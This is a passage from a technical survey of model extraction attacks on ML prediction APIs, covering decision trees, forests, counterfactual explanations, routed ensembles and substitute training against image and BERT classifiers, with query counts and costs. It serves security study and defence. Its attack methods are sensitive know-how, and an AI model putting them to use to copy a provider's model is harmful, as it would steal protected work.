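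Tramèr and colleagues reran the attack with incomplete inputs on the classification trees, rounding the scores to fewer than BigML's usual five decimals. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on four of the six trees. On the other two, IRS Tax Patterns and Email Importance, the attack was not weakened until the scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding had protected the softmax models much less.

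Rounding the scores did not protect the regression trees. Each leaf returned a different predicted value, so an attacker could identify the leaf from that value without the score. A provider could round the predictions too, but that would make the product customers pay for less precise.

The result for classification trees is the best evidence from 2016 in favour of rounding, but it is imprecise because Tramèr and colleagues gave no figures for the fidelity of the damaged copies. They also did not adapt the attack to rounding, for example by starting from many inputs, or by testing extra values along each feature in case two distant leaves look the same.

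### Why leaves share scores

If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding to four decimals would give few leaves the same score. A hundred leaves with the same label form 4,950 pairs, and with 10,000 possible scores the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.5. That number rises to about 5 with three decimals and 50 with two.

Leaf scores come from counts of training examples, so they aren't evenly spread. Two leaves that each hold four training examples, all with the same label, get the same score at any precision. This probably explains most of the collisions in the table. The Steak Survey tree has 193 leaves for 430 survey records, about two per leaf, which allows very few different scores. The IRS tree has about 600 records per leaf, and all its identifiers are distinct. It also predicts one of 51 labels, so many of its leaves would be distinguishable even if their scores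 matched. The Email Importance tree is harder to explain. It has only two labels and already had many collisions at five decimals, yet it was one of the two trees on which the attack still worked after rounding to three.

Collisions alone don't protect a tree. The Steak Survey tree had only 28 identifiers for its 193 leaves, and the attack with incomplete inputs still copied it perfectly. This is probably because a collision matters only when the attacker has to tell the colliding leaves apart. The attacker works down from the top, comparing the branches of one test at a time, so two leaves with the same score in distant parts of the tree cause no confusion. The list of features in BigML's reply also reveals which feature each node tests, whatever the node's score. Rounding can still hide a test's threshold if it gives both branches the same score.

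A provider who rounds scores should therefore also reject incomplete inputs and stop listing the features used. On the Steak Survey tree, rejecting incomplete inputs would have limited the attack to 92.45% agreement on test data, even without rounding. Tramèr and colleagues listed this as a simple change but did not test it together with rounding.

Rounding is also pointless if the API returns the leaf's identity directly. In a later comparison of commercial services, Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed Google and Microsoft as returning the exact leaf that an input reached.

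### Extracting a tree from labels

Tramèr and colleagues did not test extraction of trees from labels alone. They expected their retraining attacks to do badly because tree-training software is greedy, meaning that at each layer it chooses the test that scores best on its examples and never revises that choice. A slightly different set of examples can lead to a different first test and a different tree below it.

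In the worst case, labels are far less useful to an attacker than leaf identifiers. For example, a tree with 29 yes-or-no features might approve exactly one combination of answers. It checks the features in turn and rejects at the first mismatch, so it has 29 rejecting leaves and one approving leaf. If each leaf has a distinct identifier, the path-finding attack needs about 900 queries.

An attacker who sees only labels has to work by elimination. *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) formulates the general problem as starting from all trees of a given depth and choosing queries to shrink the set until only one tree fits the answers. In the 29-feature example there are $2^{29}$ candidates, or about 537 million. If each label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 29 queries would be enough. But almost every query returns "reject", which eliminates a single candidate,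 so the attacker may need hundreds of millions of queries.

Rounding brings the attacker closer to seeing only the label. If all 29 rejecting leaves return the same rounded score, the attacker can't use the score to tell those leaves apart, and it provides no more information than the label.

The protection works only if the attacker has no approved example. Someone who knows one approved combination can change each feature in turn and confirm with 29 queries that all of them matter. A real customer may well have such an example, and the training data must contain some, or the tree would have no leaf for approved applicants.

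A close copy of a tree is also much easier to extract than an exact one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to a 1993 algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that learns trees over yes-or-no features from labels. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the number of features, the number of nodes and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of random inputs on which the copy may be wrong. The number of queries needed for an exact copy can grow with $2^{\text{depth}}$, because very few random inputs reach the deepest leaves.

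High agreement on random inputs can be misleading for the same reason. The copy of the Email Spam tree made with complete inputs agreed with the target on every random input tested, but on only 87.20% of the test emails. The random inputs probably missed many of the leaves that real emails reach.

For trees in general, Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted importance-weighted active learning. The attacker trains a first tree on a few labelled inputs, then goes through a large pool of unlabelled ones. For each input, the attacker compares the current tree with an alternative tree that labels that input differently. If the two fit the earlier answers almost equally well, the attacker queries the input. Otherwise, the attacker queries it with a smaller probability and gives the answers to these less likely queries more weight to make up for the inputs skipped.

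They reported "comparable extraction efficiency" for trees without using scores or leaf identifiers. This is more modest than their large improvements on kernel machines, but it matters more for rounding, because rounding scores has no effect on an attack that doesn't use them.

Training a tree on randomly chosen queries is simpler than path-finding but less dependable. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) simulated both attacks on four of the BigML trees. Random queries worked better on some trees than on others, which they attributed to differences between the random inputs and the training data. Path-finding improved steadily with more queries.

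They aimed to warn the model's owner. One of their two monitors trains a tree on each customer's queries and answers, and estimates how much that customer could have learned. On the path-finding queries, this tree initially scored higher than the attacker's reconstruction. Path-finding recovers one leaf at a time and doesn't use what its queries reveal about the rest of the tree, so an attacker could get a useful copy sooner by training on the same answers.

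The other monitor records the region that each customer has explored within each leaf. With ten simulated attackers querying the GSS Survey tree, it estimated that one attacker had extracted 28% of the model after 1,000 queries. The estimate rose to 51% for three attackers who pooled 1,000 queries each, and to 69% for five. An attacker can therefore easily weaken a per-account query limit by opening more accounts, unless the provider monitors those accounts together.

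Recent theory has clarified when labels are enough. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for two-class trees. The number of label queries it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the data set's size (polylogarithmically). The algorithm requires grid-like data and a tree in which no path tests the same feature twice. The paper shows that without these conditions the number of labels grows polynomially. The Email Importance tree breaks the second condition, since it has 14 features and its longest path has 17 tests.

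*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) studies trees in which every test separates the labels into two groups with no label in common. If the learner knows the groups in advance, on the order of $k(d + \log n)$ queries are enough for $k$ labels and $d$ features, where the $\log n$ term comes from binary search. If the learner doesn't know them, the paper's method needs $2^{O(k)}(d + \log n)$ queries. Such a tree needs only one leaf per label, but the Steak Survey tree has 193 leaves for five labels, so the result doesn't cover it. The result doesn't cover the other BigML classification trees either.

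### Explanations that reveal the thresholds

Some providers return an explanation with the label. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome, such as "you would have been approved if you had earned 3,000 more". Such explanations help rejected applicants, and transparency rules such as those in the EU's AI Act encourage providers to offer them. They also reveal the position of a threshold, which an attacker who sees only labels or scores would have to find by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

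The first attacks used these explanations as extra training data. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained substitutes that closely matched their targets even with few queries. However, the explanations lie just across the target's boundary, which can shift the substitute's boundary. *DualCF* (2022) reduces this shift by also requesting a counterfactual for each counterfactual, which gives the attacker examples on both sides of the boundary. It suggests, as one countermeasure, providing explanations in only one direction, for instance to rejected applicants but not to approved ones.

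Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed how to recover a tree's predictions exactly. Their attack assumes that the API returns the nearest input with a different label, and that the attacker can restrict the search to a chosen region. It then works by dividing up the input space:

1. Query the centre of the region and ask for the nearest counterfactual within it.
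2. If there is one, split the region at the value where the counterfactual differs from the centre, and repeat on each part.
3. If there is none, the whole region has one label, and that part of the copy is finished.

In their example, both features run from 0 to 1. The centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the first split is at 0.4 on the second feature. A binary search would need 17 queries to find that threshold to within 0.00001. The third step also lets the attacker prove that a region is complete, which no finite number of labels could do when the features are continuous.

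The number of queries depends heavily on how the splits are distributed across features. The attack takes 21 queries when all ten splits are on one feature, but it can take 71 when two features have five splits each, and 2,047 when ten features have one each. Khouna and colleagues compared the attack with an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to verify it. They proved that, by this measure, no other method that divides the space in this way has a better worst case.

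The trees in the experiments did better than the worst case. The experiments used trees with depth limits from 4 to 10, and some with no limit, trained on public data about credit, income, student performance and criminal reoffending. The attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding to make a perfect copy, even though path-finding had access to leaf identifiers. The advantage was smaller for large trees trained on the data sets with the most features.

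The earlier attacks based on training a substitute model copied the target less faithfully with the same number of queries. They generally did better with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones, probably because approximate counterfactuals are more varied and don't all lie next to a boundary. The nearest counterfactual helps an attacker most when the attack uses the fact that no closer input has a different label.

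The attack assumes a level of access that a real service might not give. A lender, for example, might tell applicants the smallest change that would get them approved without letting them specify a region to search, and an attacker would then learn less from each answer. Finding the nearest counterfactual also takes a lot of computation, since Khouna and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for each one.

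A provider could round the explanations too, but an attacker could undo much of that by querying for labels. If an explanation changes one feature and gives the threshold to the nearest hundredth of that feature's range, an attacker can locate the threshold to one part in 100,000 with about ten more label queries. Rounding could also mislead applicants, who might earn the extra amount stated in the explanation and still fall just short of the threshold.

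## Combining several models into one answer: the 2016 conjecture and later tests

A provider can combine many decision trees and return a single answer to the customer. A random forest combines the predictions of perhaps a hundred trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training data. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of trees trained in sequence, each to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

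Providers combine models mostly to improve accuracy. In an example from *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a single tree explained 28% of the variation in held-out survey data, while a boosted ensemble of 500 trees explained 55%. If ensembles also resisted extraction, a provider already using one would have that protection without further changes.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues conjectured that ensembles such as random forests might be more resistant to extraction, in that attackers would obtain only "relatively coarse approximations" of them. They said they had not experimented with ensembles as targets, and their only argument was that an ensemble aggregates its members' predictions. They also warned that ensembles might still be vulnerable to evasion.

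### What each kind of combination hides

Suppose the loan classifier is a forest of 100 trees. If the API returns only the majority label, the attacker learns at most one bit per query, as with any two-class label, and doesn't see which of the $2^{100}$ possible combinations of votes produced it.

The API might instead return the share of trees that voted to approve. With 100 trees, that share can take 101 values, so it carries at most 6.66 bits, the same as a two-class score rounded to two decimals. A share of 0.87 doesn't reveal which 13 trees voted against, and there are about $7 \times 10^{15}$ possibilities. But adding trees makes the share finer, and with 1,000 trees it can carry as much information as a score rounded to three decimals.

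A forest can also average the scores of the leaves that the applicant reached. A single tree with 50 leaves returns at most 50 different scores. The average over 100 such trees can differ for almost every combination of leaves, so it is coarse only if the provider also rounds it. The exception is a forest whose trees keep splitting until every leaf contains training examples from only one class. Every leaf score is then 0 or 1, and the average is the vote share.

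### Three trees and one answer

Take three small trees that score applicants on income and debts, both in thousands:

- Tree A gives 0.2 for incomes up to 30 and 0.8 above that.
- Tree B gives 0.4 for incomes up to 45 and 0.7 above that.
- Tree C gives 0.9 for debts up to 10 and 0.3 above that.

Each tree votes to approve if its score is above 0.5.

| Income | Debts | Average score | Votes to approve | Majority label |
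|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | Up to 10 | 0.5 | 1 of 3 | reject |
| Up to 30 | Above 10 | 0.3 | 0 of 3 | reject |
| 30 to 45 | Up to 10 | 0.7 | 2 of 3 | approve |
| 30 to 45 | Above 10 | 0.5 | 1 of 3 | reject |
| Above 45 | Up to 10 | 0.8 | 3 of 3 | approve |
| Above 45 | Above 10 | 0.6 | 2 of 3 | approve |

An applicant with a low income and small debts and one with a middling income and large debts both get an average of 0.5, even though they reach different leaves in trees A and C. The average therefore doesn't identify a path, and the path-finding attack on single trees would wrongly assign both applicants to the same leaf.

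The attacker can still change one feature at a time. With debts held at 5, raising the income moves the average from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.8, and a binary search locates the jumps at incomes of 30 and 45. Raising the debts instead lowers the average by 0.2 at 10. The attacker needs a couple more queries to check that the drop is the same at other incomes, and can then fill in the whole column of averages without knowing which tree contains which threshold or how many trees there are. The vote counts reveal the same three thresholds.

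Returning only labels hides more from the attacker. With debts of 5, the label changes at an income of 30 but not at 45, and with debts of 20, it changes at 45 but not at 30. The attacker can see a tree's threshold only where the other trees are evenly split and this tree's vote decides the label, so the attacker has to search from more starting points. However, an attacker who only wants to predict labels can ignore any threshold that never changes a label.

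### More trees, and rounded averages

A real forest has many thresholds. If 1,000 of them are spread evenly over ten features, they divide the space of possible applicants into $101^{10}$ boxes, or about $10^{20}$, which is too many for an attack that explores one box at a time to finish. This is about the strongest argument for the conjecture.

The attacker doesn't have to explore every box, though, because the trees' contributions add up. If each tree has a single split, crossing a threshold changes the total by the same amount whatever the values of the other features. Finding all 1,000 thresholds takes one search along each feature, with 17 halvings per threshold, or about 17,000 queries. A boosted classifier usually converts its total into a probability with the logistic function, but the attacker can reverse this by taking the logit of an exact score. Deeper trees are harder to extract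 because a threshold near the bottom affects only inputs that pass the tests above it.

Rounding becomes more effective when the provider averages many trees. Suppose two neighbouring leaves in one tree differ by 0.3. With that tree alone, a score rounded to two decimals always shows the difference. In a forest of 100 trees, the same split moves the average by only 0.003, which changes the rounded score about 30% of the time. An attacker could first alter other features to bring the average close to a rounding threshold, as Adler did with biometric match scores. A forest has many splits that each move the average slightly, which helps the attacker do this, but not as precisely as with a logistic model.

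Tramèr and colleagues rounded the scores of softmax models and single trees, but not those of forests. Rounding a forest's average looks more promising than rounding one tree's score, and it would be easy to test.

### Committees of linear classifiers

An ensemble can also be made of linear classifiers that vote. The label then changes along a boundary made of flat pieces, each belonging to a different member. Lowd and Meek's attack gets the ratios between weights from the points where the label flips, which works only if those points all lie on the same flat boundary. In an ensemble, raising the income might cross one member's boundary and raising the debts another's, so the computed ratio would mix the weights of two models instead of giving the correct ratio for either one.

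Tramèr and colleagues noted that the attack does not apply to combined boundaries of this kind, and cited Stevens and Lowd's *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (2013). Evasion takes no more queries than exact copying, because anyone with an exact copy can search for an evasion offline. Any lower bound on the number of queries needed to evade a committee therefore also applies to copying it exactly.

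When the features are continuous, an attacker can partly repair the method by starting at a boundary point and taking steps so small that one member causes all the flips. This recovers one flat piece of the boundary. Finding all the other pieces is harder, since a member may decide the outcome only in a small region of the input space. Missing such a region would make the copy inexact but barely affect its agreement with the original on ordinary inputs.

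### Experiments on forests

Khouna and colleagues provide the clearest result on real forests, having applied their counterfactual attack to random forests as well as to single trees. Any forest has an equivalent single tree that makes the same predictions, though that tree may be very large. Their attack reconstructs such a tree directly. It uses queries that return the nearest input that changes the forest's final label, so it does not require the individual trees' votes.

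They trained the forests on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, and repeated each experiment five times. The averages were:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in all trees | Queries for a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The forest of 100 trees needed about one query for every 53 nodes. Across forests of different sizes, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so ten times as many nodes meant about 2.4 times as many queries. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Many of the trees' splits repeat or cancel one another, and the combined function is much simpler than the trees that compute it.

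These numbers are a poor guide to larger problems. The COMPAS data have five features, all discrete and three of them yes-or-no, so there are few distinct inputs on which the trees can differ. The attack can require far more queries when the splits are spread over many features. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, also object that deployed explanation services rarely provide the region-restricted counterfactuals that the attack needs. Khouna and colleagues designed the attack for boosted trees too, but ran it only on single trees and random forests.

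An API that returns only labels gives the attacker much less information, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues described extraction methods for random forests that use labels alone, as they had for single trees. They also listed Google and Microsoft as returning leaf nodes for random forests. If a reply identifies the leaf reached in each tree, an attacker can extract the trees separately, so combining their votes gives no protection.

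### Training one student on the combined answer

An attacker can also ignore the ensemble's structure and train a single model on its answers, as in distillation. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) lists random forests among the models that researchers have attacked by training substitute models.

Khouna and colleagues included attacks of this type in their comparison. With 3,000 queries, substitute forests agreed with the COMPAS forests on 98% to 100% of inputs, whether the inputs were random or came from the test data. Neural-network substitutes did worse. Giving the attacker the target's settings made little difference, so hiding the size of the forest would probably not help the provider. However, all these substitutes learned from counterfactuals as well as labels, so the result is weak evidence about an API that returns only a combined label or score.

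Forests may even be easier to copy by retraining than single trees. Tramèr and colleagues expected retraining to do badly on a single tree because its structure is so sensitive to the training examples. A forest averages out much of that sensitivity, so two forests trained on similar examples will tend to agree more often than two single trees would. This can help the attacker's substitute match the target forest.

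A defender of the conjecture could reply that the student has to be large enough, and a larger student usually needs more queries. In the survey example at the start of this section, an attacker who used a single tree of ordinary size might lose much of what the 500 boosted trees had learned. That comparison is only suggestive, because the single tree was trained as an ordinary predictor and not to imitate the ensemble. It also suggests that the obstacle is the size of the combined function. A single neural network of similar complexity might be just as hard to copy, in which case combining models adds no protection of its own.

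A direct test of the conjecture would train a single tree and a forest on the same data, put both behind the same API, and compare the best substitutes at equal query budgets. It would repeat the comparison for labels, vote shares, full averages and rounded averages. None of the experiments above does this. Khouna and colleagues come closest, since they attacked both trees and forests on COMPAS, but their attacker received counterfactuals throughout. Their results are evidence that aggregation alone doesn't prevent accurate extraction, but they don't show how much harder it makes extraction for an attacker who sees only combined scores.

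### Sending each query to one member

Some researchers have designed ensembles specifically to resist extraction. *MISLEADER* (2025), for example, uses ensembles of distilled models. *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) proposes sending each query to one of five neural networks, without combining their answers.

The defence relies on the attacker not having the original training images and having to query with others. Kariyappa and colleagues trained the five networks together to classify real images correctly and to disagree about unrelated ones. To produce the disagreement, they added a penalty for every unrelated image:

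$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(y_a, y_b)\big)$$

Here $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the lists of class scores from two of the networks. Their cosine is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction, so training pushes the networks towards different answers, most strongly for the pairs that agree most.

A separate small network, trained on a secret task, selects which of the five networks answers each image. Honest customers notice little, because the five agree on ordinary images. The service's accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of a single model's. An attacker who sends unrelated images gets inconsistent answers because the queries go to different networks, and a substitute trained on those answers learns a boundary that is no use on real images.

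The service chooses a network based on the image's general appearance, so a slightly altered copy usually goes to the same one. If the service chose at random each time, an attacker could repeat the query and average the replies. Kariyappa and colleagues wanted to prevent this because they thought the average was easier to copy, since it varies continuously with the input and their routed answers don't. So for neural networks, they expected roughly the opposite of what Tramèr and colleagues had suspected about ensembles.

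They tested the defence mainly against Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries the target with images from another data set and trains a substitute on the scores. The attacker had 50,000 queries. The figures are the substitute's accuracy on real test images:

| Target's task | Single model | Five routed models, ordinary training | Five routed models, trained to disagree | Same, against an averaging attack |
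|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 90.18% | 88.04% | 51.34% | 72.00% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 34.76% | 30.11% | 15.28% | 15.02% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 85.39% | 84.25% | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 53.04% | 50.44% | 41.16% | 50.98% |
| Flowers, 17 classes | 69.85% | 54.78% | 30.15% | 54.78% |

On every task except flowers, routing among five ordinarily trained networks reduced the accuracy of the attacker's substitute by less than five percentage points. Most of the protection came from training the networks to disagree. It also worked when the API returned only labels, reducing the substitute's accuracy on digits from 61.20% to 41.25%. But the experiment didn't include an API that averaged its members' scores, so it doesn't test the 2016 conjecture either.

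The averaging attack in the last column was Kariyappa and colleagues' own adaptive attack. For every image, the attacker sent five versions with large random changes to position, shape and colour, hoping that they would reach different networks. The attacker then trained the substitute on the average reply. This attack used five times as many queries and recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on digits and flowers, and more than four-fifths on CIFAR-100. It didn't help on the other two tasks. Kariyappa and colleagues attributed the remaining protection to the secret routing, which still sent most altered versions to the same network, and to the changes themselves, which could alter a network's answer.

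*Isolation and Induction* (2023) groups the design with defences that rely on the attacker lacking suitable data, and the results support this. A different attack starts from a few real images and queries with modified versions of them. Against the clothing classifier, its substitute reached 73.28% without the defence and 72.34% with it. On digits, the defence still lowered the substitute's score by about nine points, and on the harder image sets this attack did badly with or without the defence. An attacker with a large collection of real images should do better still, because the five networks agree on real images.

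## Neural networks: training a copy on rounded scores or labels (2016 to 2023)

The largest neural network that Tramèr and colleagues described attacking in 2016 had 2,225 parameters. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) attacked networks with at least 486,011 parameters. Equation solving doesn't scale to models of that size. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the 2016 approach on their image classifiers, and the copies did no better than guessing.

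Attackers of large networks therefore mostly stopped trying to recover the weights and trained a substitute to imitate the target's answers, as in the 2016 retraining attacks on small models. They usually start from a network already trained on public data, and they don't need to know the target's design. Orekondy and colleagues used each of two standard types of image network to copy the other, and the copies were about as accurate as when both networks were the same type.

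Engineers already used a similar procedure, distillation, to compress a large model into a smaller one by training the small model on the large one's outputs. Training on scores can work better than training on correct labels. When Orekondy and colleagues let the attacker query an object classifier with the images it was trained on, the copy classified 82.6% of test images correctly, compared with 78.8% for the target. They credited the scores with keeping the copy from overfitting. On their three other tasks, the copy was less accurate than the target.

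Training on returned scores is still a standard attack in research. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses two extraction attacks, Knockoff Nets and plain training on the target's scores. The tests of restricted outputs below are older and targeted image classifiers and BERT language models from several generations ago.

### What the wrong classes add

Suppose a five-class image classifier scores a photograph of a cat as 0.6834 for "cat", 0.2579 for "dog" and 0.0462 for "fox", with almost nothing for "truck" and "ship". Unlike the label "cat", the scores show that the picture looks much more like a dog than a truck. An attacker with only labels would need many labelled photographs to learn that. Distillation relies on this information about the wrong classes.

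Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the returned scores $p$ and the substitute's prediction $q$:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

The table holds the substitute's prediction fixed and varies only what the API returns. The four-decimal scores stand in for full precision.

| Class | Substitute's prediction | Full precision | Two decimals | One decimal | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
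| Cat | 0.60 | 0.6834 | 0.68 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.2579 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.10 | 0.0462 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.03 | 0.0089 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Ship | 0.02 | 0.0036 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0 |
| **Cross-entropy** | | 0.8583 | 0.8580 | 0.7735 | 0.5108 |

Rounding to two decimals changes the loss by 0.0003, partly because the rounding errors happen to nearly cancel for this picture. A lower loss doesn't mean better training data. A substitute that matched the full-precision scores exactly would still have a loss of 0.814, while one that matched the label exactly would have a loss of zero.

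The direction in which each answer pushes the substitute matters more. In a network that ends in a softmax, one training step changes the total behind class $i$ in proportion to $p_i - q_i$. For "dog", the difference is +0.008 with full precision, +0.010 with two decimals, +0.050 with one decimal and −0.250 with the label alone. The substitute's score for "dog" was almost right, but the label pushes it hard in the wrong direction. Other photographs, some of them labelled "dog", have to correct this.

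Rounding scores to two decimals changes the gradient on each of the copy's logits by at most 0.005 per query. Rounding raises some scores and lowers others, so these errors tend to cancel over a large set of queries. Equation solving converts scores to logits, which magnifies the rounding error when the target model is confident. Cross-entropy uses the scores directly, so a confident model doesn't get that extra protection against this kind of training.

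Rounding can still remove useful information. The exact scores make "truck" about two and a half times as likely as "ship", but rounding to one decimal makes both zero. If the target gives one class 0.998, even rounding to two decimals turns that score into 1.00 and the rest into 0.00, which reveals only the label. With many classes, every score can round to zero. A classifier that scored 256 classes equally would give each about 0.0039, which rounds to 0.00.

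### Tests with real images and text

Orekondy and colleagues tested restricted outputs on a classifier with exactly that many classes. The target recognised 256 kinds of object, and the attacker queried it with images from ImageNet, a large public collection whose categories only partly overlapped with the target's. They measured each copy's accuracy as a share of what the attack achieved with full scores:

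| What the API returned | Copy's accuracy, relative to full scores |
|---|---|
| Scores rounded to two decimals | 99% |
| Five highest scores | 96% |
| Two highest scores | 91% |
| Label only | 76% to 84%, depending on the query budget |

Rounding scores to two decimals barely harmed the attacker's copy, so the scores below half a percent, which round to zero, can't have mattered much. Returning only labels harmed the copy more, though it remained useful. If the provider reveals even the top two classes with their scores, the copy regains a good part of what it loses under label-only access.

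With full scores and 60,000 ImageNet queries, the attack produced copies that scored 75.4% on the object task, where the target scored 78.8%, and 68.0% on naming 200 bird species, where the target scored 76.5%. The bird copy reached its score even though about 99% of the species had no matching ImageNet category. Against a commercial service that described faces, about \$30 of queries was enough to train a copy that performed 76% to 82% as well as the service.

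Returning only labels hindered the attacker much less in tests on text. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. The attacker started from the same public model and sent the API sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. For tasks that needed two pieces of text, the attacker made the second by replacing words in the first or by sampling words from it to form a nonsensical question.

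| Task | Classes | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy, full scores | Copy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST2) | 2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 3 | 392,702 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% |

Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding the scores "is not a viable defense strategy". The first two rows support this. The BoolQ row is weaker evidence, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Neither BoolQ copy had learned much, so hiding the scores could not have lowered accuracy by much. With 50 times as many queries and full scores, the BoolQ copy reached 72.7%, but they didn't repeat that attack with labels only.

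On MNLI, withholding the scores hurt this attacker less than halving the number of queries would have. A copy trained on full scores with half the queries reached 75.9% accuracy, and the label-only copy trained with all the queries did better. The attack cost an estimated \$388, and an attacker willing to pay that would probably pay for some more queries.

### When labels cost more

One obvious difference between the two sets of results is the number of classes. A two-class score reveals the target model's confidence, but there is only one wrong class to learn about. With 256 classes, a label leaves out the relative likelihoods of the other 255. The targets, the data and the starting models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

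Juuti and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of inputs matters at least as much as whether the API returns scores or labels. They trained copies of a digit classifier and a 43-class traffic-sign classifier, using only real images of digits and signs. With 5 to 50 images per class, copies trained on full scores agreed with the target at most three percentage points more often than copies trained on labels. One might expect scores to help most when there are so few queries, here at most 500 images for the digits and 2,150 for the signs.

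Training on labels instead of scores reduced the copy's accuracy much more on Kariyappa and colleagues' undefended digit classifier, from 90% to 61%. This is plausibly because the queries were images from another data set, such as pictures of shoes, which have no correct digit label. For such an image, the label "7" may mean only that 7 scored slightly higher than several other unlikely digits, whereas the scores would show how close the others were. A real photograph of a 7 gets a high score for "7" anyway, so the label loses little information.

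This makes label-only access more useful to a provider whose customers submit hard-to-obtain data, such as medical scans, than to one that classifies film reviews. It also means that a small budget alone does not make scores valuable. Scores saved far more queries in the 2016 attacks on small networks, but those attacks used the scores to solve for the parameters.

### Attacking without any real data

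An attacker with no suitable data has to invent the inputs, and random noise works poorly. Juuti and colleagues tried line-search retraining, the 2016 attack that starts from random inputs. Even after 102,400 queries answered with full scores, the copy's agreement with the digit classifier was only 6.3%. For traffic signs it was 0.2%.

Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, found a way to improve the invented images as the attack proceeds. It begins with noise and alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker queries the target with the current images and trains the substitute on the answers. In the second, the attacker creates new images using the substitute:

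1. Make up a list of class scores at random, for example 0.7 for one digit and 0.3 for another.
2. Start from an image of pure noise.
3. Adjust its pixels until the substitute's prediction matches the made-up scores.

The second step needs no queries, because the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the substitute's prediction. As the substitute improves, the images become more informative about the target, though people can't recognise anything in them.

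On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack produced a copy with 84.60% accuracy, compared with 91.12% for the target. Using noise alone gave 11.72%, barely above guessing, and using images from another public data set gave 48.73%.

Yuan and colleagues then restricted the outputs. One test rounded the scores to two decimals. Another returned only the top class with its score, and the attacker shared the missing probability equally among the other classes. The figures are the copy's accuracy:

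| Target's task | Full scores | Two decimals | Top class and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Yuan and colleagues reported that rounding to two decimals affected none of the attacks. The copies' best accuracy during training rose by a reported 0.55% on average (the table's figures give 0.81 percentage points), and their final accuracy fell by 0.30%. The rise shouldn't be taken as a benefit of rounding, because it comes entirely from the digits copy, and the other three got slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues suggested that a little uncertainty in the scores can sometimes help training. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain that copy's improvement, so the safe reading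 is that rounding to two decimals made no meaningful difference.

Keeping only the top score hurt the copy more, mainly on the photographs, where the copy lost 11 percentage points. This method hides the differences between the other scores, which rounding to two decimals keeps. For the cat picture, an attacker who receives only "cat, 0.6834" and splits the rest equally gives "dog", "fox", "truck" and "ship" 0.079 each, which is far too low for the dog and far too high for the truck.

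For the digits and the Japanese characters, Yuan and colleagues also tried rounding the scores to every number of decimals from five down to zero. Rounding to two to five decimals had no effect on the attack's success, and rounding to one weakened the attack without stopping it. With no decimals, a class gets 1 if its score is above one half and 0 otherwise, so the API in effect returns only a label, or all zeros if no score is above one half. Copies trained on these outputs still exceeded 80% accuracy.

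That last attack was close to a label-only attack with no real data, and it succeeded on two easy tasks. This does not show that it would work on photographs, where withholding all but the top score had already made extraction less effective.

The number of queries needed was the better protection in these experiments. The attack took about 120 million for the digits, characters or house numbers, which Yuan and colleagues priced at \$30,000. It took about 750 million for the CIFAR-10 photographs, at \$187,500, or 12,500 queries for each of the data set's 60,000 images. They argued that this is still cheaper than hiring experts and collecting data. That may be true, but a provider would almost certainly notice a customer sending that many images of static.

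An attacker with a few real images needs considerably fewer queries. Using only labels, Juuti and colleagues started with ten real images per class and generated the rest by altering them, often in directions that moved the substitute towards another class. With about 100,000 queries, the substitute reached up to 97% agreement with the digit classifier. The traffic signs were harder, and the best method, random colour changes, reached 64%.

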